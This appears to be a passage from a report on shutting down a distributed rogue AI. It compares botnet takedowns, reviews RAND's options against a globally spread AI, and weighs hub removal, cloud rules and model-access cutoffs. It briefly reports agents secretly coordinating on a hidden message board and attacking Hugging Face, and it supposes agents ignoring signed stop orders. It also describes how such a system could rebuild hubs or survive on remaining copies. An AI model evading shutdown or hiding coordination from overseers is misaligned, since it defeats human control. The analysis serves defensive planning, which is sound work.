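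Emotet spread by email, and its operators rented out access to the infected computers, which they managed through several hundred servers around the world. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) reports that authorities from eight countries took control of the servers in January 2021 and redirected the infected computers to their own servers. On 25 April, German police used the captured system to send the computers a module that uninstalled Emotet, according to HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot* (2021). Controlling the hubs let the police reach all the infected computers without tracking down each owner.

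Emotet still came back in November 2021, almost ten months after the seizure. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) explains that another botnet, TrickBot, installed Emotet on computers it had already infected. The new botnet was small at first, but Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* reports a significant number of infections in the first quarter of 2022. The police had seized the servers and removed Emotet from the infected computers, but its operators still had their software and a partner willing to help.

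### Did GameOver Zeus need a central server?

The GameOver Zeus botnet stole banking passwords. Its computers could pass commands to each other, so they did not all depend on a central server for instructions. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*, it had infected between 500,000 and 1 million computers and caused losses of over $100 million.

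This design didn't protect it. The computers still had to request instructions, and in late May 2014, with a court's permission, investigators redirected those requests to substitute servers. The operators tried to resist, but the U.S. Department of Justice announced that the operation had freed more than 300,000 computers in one weekend.

About six weeks later, all or nearly all of the active infected computers were communicating only with the substitute server, according to *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*. Yet the number of infected computers had fallen by only 31%. The botnet was out of action mainly because the authorities kept control of its communications. If the criminals had regained control then, they would have recovered more than two-thirds of their network.

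Instead, somebody started again with a new version, which appeared on 10 July 2014. Dell SecureWorks' *Gameover Zeus re-emerges without peer-to-peer capability* reports that it used central servers, perhaps because these were quicker to set up. Researchers took over one of the addresses it used, and 177 infected computers contacted that address in twelve hours. Others may have used different addresses, but the new network was probably far smaller than the old one. So a peer-to-peer network can be harder to disrupt than a central server, but also harder to rebuild.

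### Who could switch off Mozi?

Mozi was a peer-to-peer botnet of home routers, cameras and similar devices. It infected more than 1.5 million of them after 2019, and China arrested its creators in 2021, according to The Record. After their arrest, Mozi continued to infect thousands of devices a day until August 2023, SC Media reports.

Then Mozi nearly disappeared, first in India and about a week later in China. *Who killed Mozi*, by the security company ESET, traces this to a command to install an update that shut down the original program and replaced it. The devices accepted it because the sender had signed it with the correct private key. ESET suggests that the sender was either Mozi's creators or the Chinese police, who could have forced the creators to cooperate.

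The hub that controls a network therefore doesn't have to be a particular machine. Any computer with the key could send Mozi commands, so seizing one server would not have removed this hub. But one person with the key could switch off the botnet, even though it had outlasted its creators' arrest.

Destroying such a key prevents anyone from sending new instructions, while capturing it lets an authority send its own. If every copy of Mozi's key had vanished, the devices would have kept following their last instructions. If five record-keepers share a signing key and any three can sign, an authority can prevent all future updates by destroying three shares, or send its own update, including an instruction to stop, by capturing three.

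Botnet software automatically obeys a correctly signed order, but an agent that runs on a language model might treat an unexpected order to stop as a trick, even if the signature is correct. Capturing the signing key would work more reliably if the software that runs the model checked for the order and shut the model down.

### Websites that came back within days

Seized websites can return much faster than botnets. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied websites that customers pay to flood other people's servers with traffic. In December 2022, police seized 49 of these sites' addresses, which closed about half of the services then operating. Over half of the seized sites returned, typically within a day. Police seized 13 more in May 2023, and all of those sites returned, typically within two days.

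But the sites got 80% to 90% fewer visits at their new addresses. The first round of seizures also cut the number of attacks worldwide by 20% to 40%, but the effect lasted at most about six weeks, and the second round made little difference. Vu and colleagues found signs in online discussions that some operators had given up and that customers felt less safe.

The owners opened a new site in about a day, but their customers still had to find it. The agents in OpenAI's tests had the same problem after OpenAI erased their message board.

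### What depends on each kind of hub?

The table applies this evidence to the hubs of a distributed AI. The replacement times come from very different systems, so they're only rough guides.

| Hub | What depends on it | How it could be replaced | Likely effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre that trains a model (computing) | Training a new frontier model | By another data centre with enough free chips, or a new one, which takes a year or more | Stops the training, but existing copies keep running |
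| Server with a whole copy (computing) | The agents that run on it | By another large enough server, within minutes or hours | Slows the system, and stops it only if no copy can run elsewhere |
| Rented model (computing) | Every agent that uses it | By another company's model or a downloadable one, within minutes or weeks | Stops those agents until they switch |
| Message board (relay) | News and requests for help | By another shared service, in about a day in OpenAI's tests | Blinds the agents, and may split them into groups |
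| Coordinator (deciding) | Assigning work and settling disputes | By another copy of the model, in seconds with an automatic election, or longer if its notes are lost | Slows the system |
| List of addresses or file store (service) | Finding other nodes and getting files | By a new site, in a day or two for the seized websites | Blinds newcomers, while established nodes can often continue |
| Signing key (service and deciding) | New commands and updates | By another key, if the nodes will accept one | Stops changes, but current work continues |

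Computing hubs are the only hubs the AI needs in order to run. Losing any of the others makes it less coordinated, less informed or less able to change, and weakening it in these ways can still be very useful to an authority.

### Removing a coordinator or removing the copies

When police arrest the leader of a criminal gang, the gang may lose skills and contacts that nobody else has. But in a team of AI agents with the same parameters, any agent could do the coordinator's job equally well if it had the same information. Removing the coordinator destroys only its notes and its memory of the work so far, and the team may have copies of those.

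Removing the machines that hold whole copies does much more lasting damage. Suppose an AI has 10,000 copies, of which 9,000 run in three data centres and the other 1,000 each run on a separate server. Closing the data centres removes 90% of its capacity. If the work divides easily, the AI now works a tenth as fast, and it may have to give up tasks that need thousands of copies at once. But the remaining 1,000 copies are whole and as skilled as before.

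One remaining copy of the model would be enough to restore the others, if there were machines to run them. A 10 Gbps link could send the 8-bit version of DeepSeek-V3 in 9 minutes, and a 60 Mbps home connection could send it in 25 hours. If an authority seized the AI's servers, the loss would therefore be harder to recover from than if it deleted the model and returned them, because the AI can copy its parameters but not GPUs.

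The AI might even survive the loss of every whole copy by running as a slower and less reliable pipeline on smaller machines.

### Why target hubs?

Hubs are few and easier to find than ordinary nodes. The police needed to take over several hundred servers to reach all of Emotet's infected computers. Investigators can also learn a lot about the rest of the system from a hub. METR could reconstruct how the agents organised the attack on Hugging Face partly because most of their messages were on one board.

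An attack on hubs can also work if it's repeated often enough. Suppose a system needs time R to replace a hub, and the authority needs time D to find and remove the replacement. The system then lacks a hub for this share of the time:

R / (R + D)

If rebuilding a hub takes a day and finding the new one takes another day, the system has no hub half the time. If rebuilding takes 300 days, about as long as it took for Emotet, and finding the new hub takes 30, the system has no hub 91% of the time. But if the system can elect a new leader in 2 seconds and the authority needs a day to find it, the system has no leader only 0.002% of the time. Removing hubs frequently therefore works well against a large data centre but hardly at all against a coordinator that any other node can replace.

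The time without a hub is useful if the authority acts during it. After the GameOver Zeus operation, internet providers and computer owners cleaned infected machines while the criminals could not control them. With a distributed AI, investigators could use the time to find the servers that hold copies.

### When does removal only buy time?

Emotet, GameOver Zeus and the seized websites all returned in some form. In each case the authorities removed machines or addresses, but somebody still had the software, the skills and a reason to rebuild.

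The infected computers in a botnet couldn't plan the network's recovery, so recovery depended on a few people, whereas every agent in a distributed AI might be able to plan it. If a distributed AI lost its coordinators or its message board, it would therefore probably recover faster than botnets did.

A distributed AI is also more vulnerable than a botnet because it needs more powerful machines. Emotet could run on an ordinary office computer and Mozi on a home router, whereas a large language model needs hundreds of gigabytes of memory and, to run quickly, expensive chips. Far fewer machines are suitable, and most of their owners would notice somebody else using them. So the evidence from botnets probably understates the effect of removing computing hubs.

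Removing a hub can also make the remaining copies more dangerous. Suppose an owner tells 1,000 agents to block all traffic from a network that seems to be attacking the company. An hour later, the owner learns that the traffic comes from a hospital and sends a correction. If an authority has removed the message board in the meantime, the agents never receive the correction and keep blocking the hospital, even though they all still have the same goals.

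Agents' goals can also become outdated. If the owner changes the plan, agents that lost contact before the change will keep following the old one, and may even work against agents that have the new one. The Mozi botnet kept infecting devices for two years after its creators were arrested. Its devices could operate without new orders, though nobody has shown that they received none during that time.

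These problems are worse if the agents can learn. Groups that train separately diverge, so an argument or signed order that would stop one may not stop another. An authority that has split a hostile AI into ten groups may then have to find and stop each one separately, and it may have destroyed the only channel for ordering them all to stop.

Capturing a hub avoids many of these problems. The police could uninstall Emotet because they had taken control of its servers rather than just switching them off. But capturing a hub takes preparation, and there may be no time for that during an attack that is doing serious damage.

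Other people may depend on the same hub. Cloudflare can close a training run's storage accounts without much effect on anyone else, but shutting down Cloudflare itself would disrupt a large part of the web. An authority also has to know which AI it is dealing with. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants acted as senior US security officials during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to find out who was responsible.

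### What could a government do without a hub to target?

An AI might have spread so widely that nobody could find its hubs, or might not need any. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three extreme responses to a rogue AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens a catastrophe. Vermeer considered only options that could work worldwide and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice.

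The first option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth to damage electronics on the ground with electromagnetic pulses. Vermeer estimates that one explosion produces a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Buildings weaken the pulse, so its effect on computers is very uncertain. Windowless metal walls cut its strength to a tenth, and large data centres may offer similar protection. The pulses might damage power grids more than computers, but people would need the grids as much as the AI does. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and strike back. Vermeer concludes that this may not be a viable option.

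The second option is to shut down the internet, and the paper considers three ways of doing so:

- The largest network operators could withdraw the routes that direct traffic between networks. This might make nearly the whole internet unreachable, but a government would need control of most of these companies at once, and many are outside the United States.
- The operators of the root servers could shut down the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve operators have their headquarters in the United States and the other three are in allied countries, so Vermeer considers this more practical. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most of the system would work for about another day, and an AI might not need website names at all.
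- Workers could disconnect the places where networks exchange traffic, along with the undersea cables. There are over 1,000 exchange points and over 600 existing or planned cables. Closing the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but some would still get through by other routes.

Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine and organise this without the internet. Hospitals, banks and power companies would lose their connections too.

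A partial shutdown would also affect some kinds of cooperation much more than others. If two regions had only a 10 Mbps satellite link between them, it could still carry the text of about 3,000 agents writing 100 tokens per second each, but sending the 140 GB of Llama 3 70B would take 31 hours. So losing the fast links would make it hard for distant agents to train together or spread new copies of a model, but agents that already had copies could keep exchanging messages.

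The third option is to release other AI programs against the rogue AI. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto the same machines and use up their computing power. Another would hunt for the rogue AI and delete it. The hunter might have an advantage, because its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal computing power. But a program capable enough to win might also escape its owners' control. Vermeer considers this option more likely to work than the other two, but highly speculative.

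Vermeer suggests that governments could combine the options, with electromagnetic pulses as a last resort, but doubts that even this would be enough. Vermeer's main conclusions are that governments should plan together before a crisis and that preventing one is extremely important.

These conclusions leave open whether targeting hubs would work. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, because they don't have a worldwide effect. Vermeer writes that such measures would probably be better than electromagnetic pulses if the authorities can identify specific targets. The paper's pessimistic conclusions apply mainly to an AI that has already spread beyond the places a government can find.

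### Rules for visible data centres

A rule that applies only to large data centres can control the training of new frontier models fairly well for now, because training runs over the internet have been far smaller. If that gap closes, the rule will miss more frontier training.

The same rule is much less useful for controlling copies that already exist. A server with eight B200 GPUs can run DeepSeek-V3 and uses about 14 kilowatts, roughly as much as two electric cars charging at home. An inspector looking for buildings that use as much electricity as a city will miss that server. The inspector will also miss someone adjusting an existing model, since that can take as little as a day or so on one GPU.

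Most servers of this size are in data centres, though, even when the customer rents only one. A cloud company knows which accounts are using its machines and can shut them off. Rules that require cloud companies to know their customers and respond quickly to an emergency would therefore cover many more copies than rules for giant training sites alone. Governments could also track the most powerful chips after they are sold, which would help them find private servers.

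These rules would limit how large and fast a distributed AI could become, even though none of them would cover every machine. That limit matters because an AI with 100 copies can do much less than one with 100,000.

### Cutting off access to a model

If 1,000 agents run on laptops in 50 countries but rent their model from one company, that company can stop all of them by refusing their requests, without finding the laptops. But it has to recognise which accounts belong to the agents, and this is harder if they look like ordinary customers.

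The agents might switch to another company's model. Providers could prevent this by agreeing beforehand how to warn each other and what evidence justifies cutting off a customer. Such an agreement would also give a few companies a lot of power over people who depend on their models, so customers would need a way to appeal mistakes.

This kind of control works only while the company alone has the parameters, so it doesn't exist for models that anyone can download. For other models, a single theft could end it permanently, because the thief can make more copies and the company can't take them back. Protecting the parameters therefore does more to keep a distributed AI stoppable than any plan for shutting down its message boards.

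### Acting before the copies spread

The chance of finding every copy falls quickly as the number of copies grows. Suppose investigators have a 95% chance of finding each copy, independent of whether they find the others. They would have a 60% chance of finding all the copies if there were 10, but only a 0.6% chance if there were 100. If the number of copies doubled every day, it would grow from 10 to 100 in a little over three days.

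A real AI might spread much more slowly, because each copy needs a large enough machine. Investigators might also do better than this example suggests, since one copy's records could lead them to others. But the delay before anyone acts would still matter a lot, and it can be long. OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages for nearly two months when the company erased their first board without knowing it was there.

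Early on, the copies usually run on machines owned by one or a few companies. Those companies can stop the copies, keep the evidence and repair the fault without asking another government to cut power or close a network. They can do this quickly only if they have already decided who may order a shutdown and have tested that it works when the people who run the affected service are busy elsewhere.
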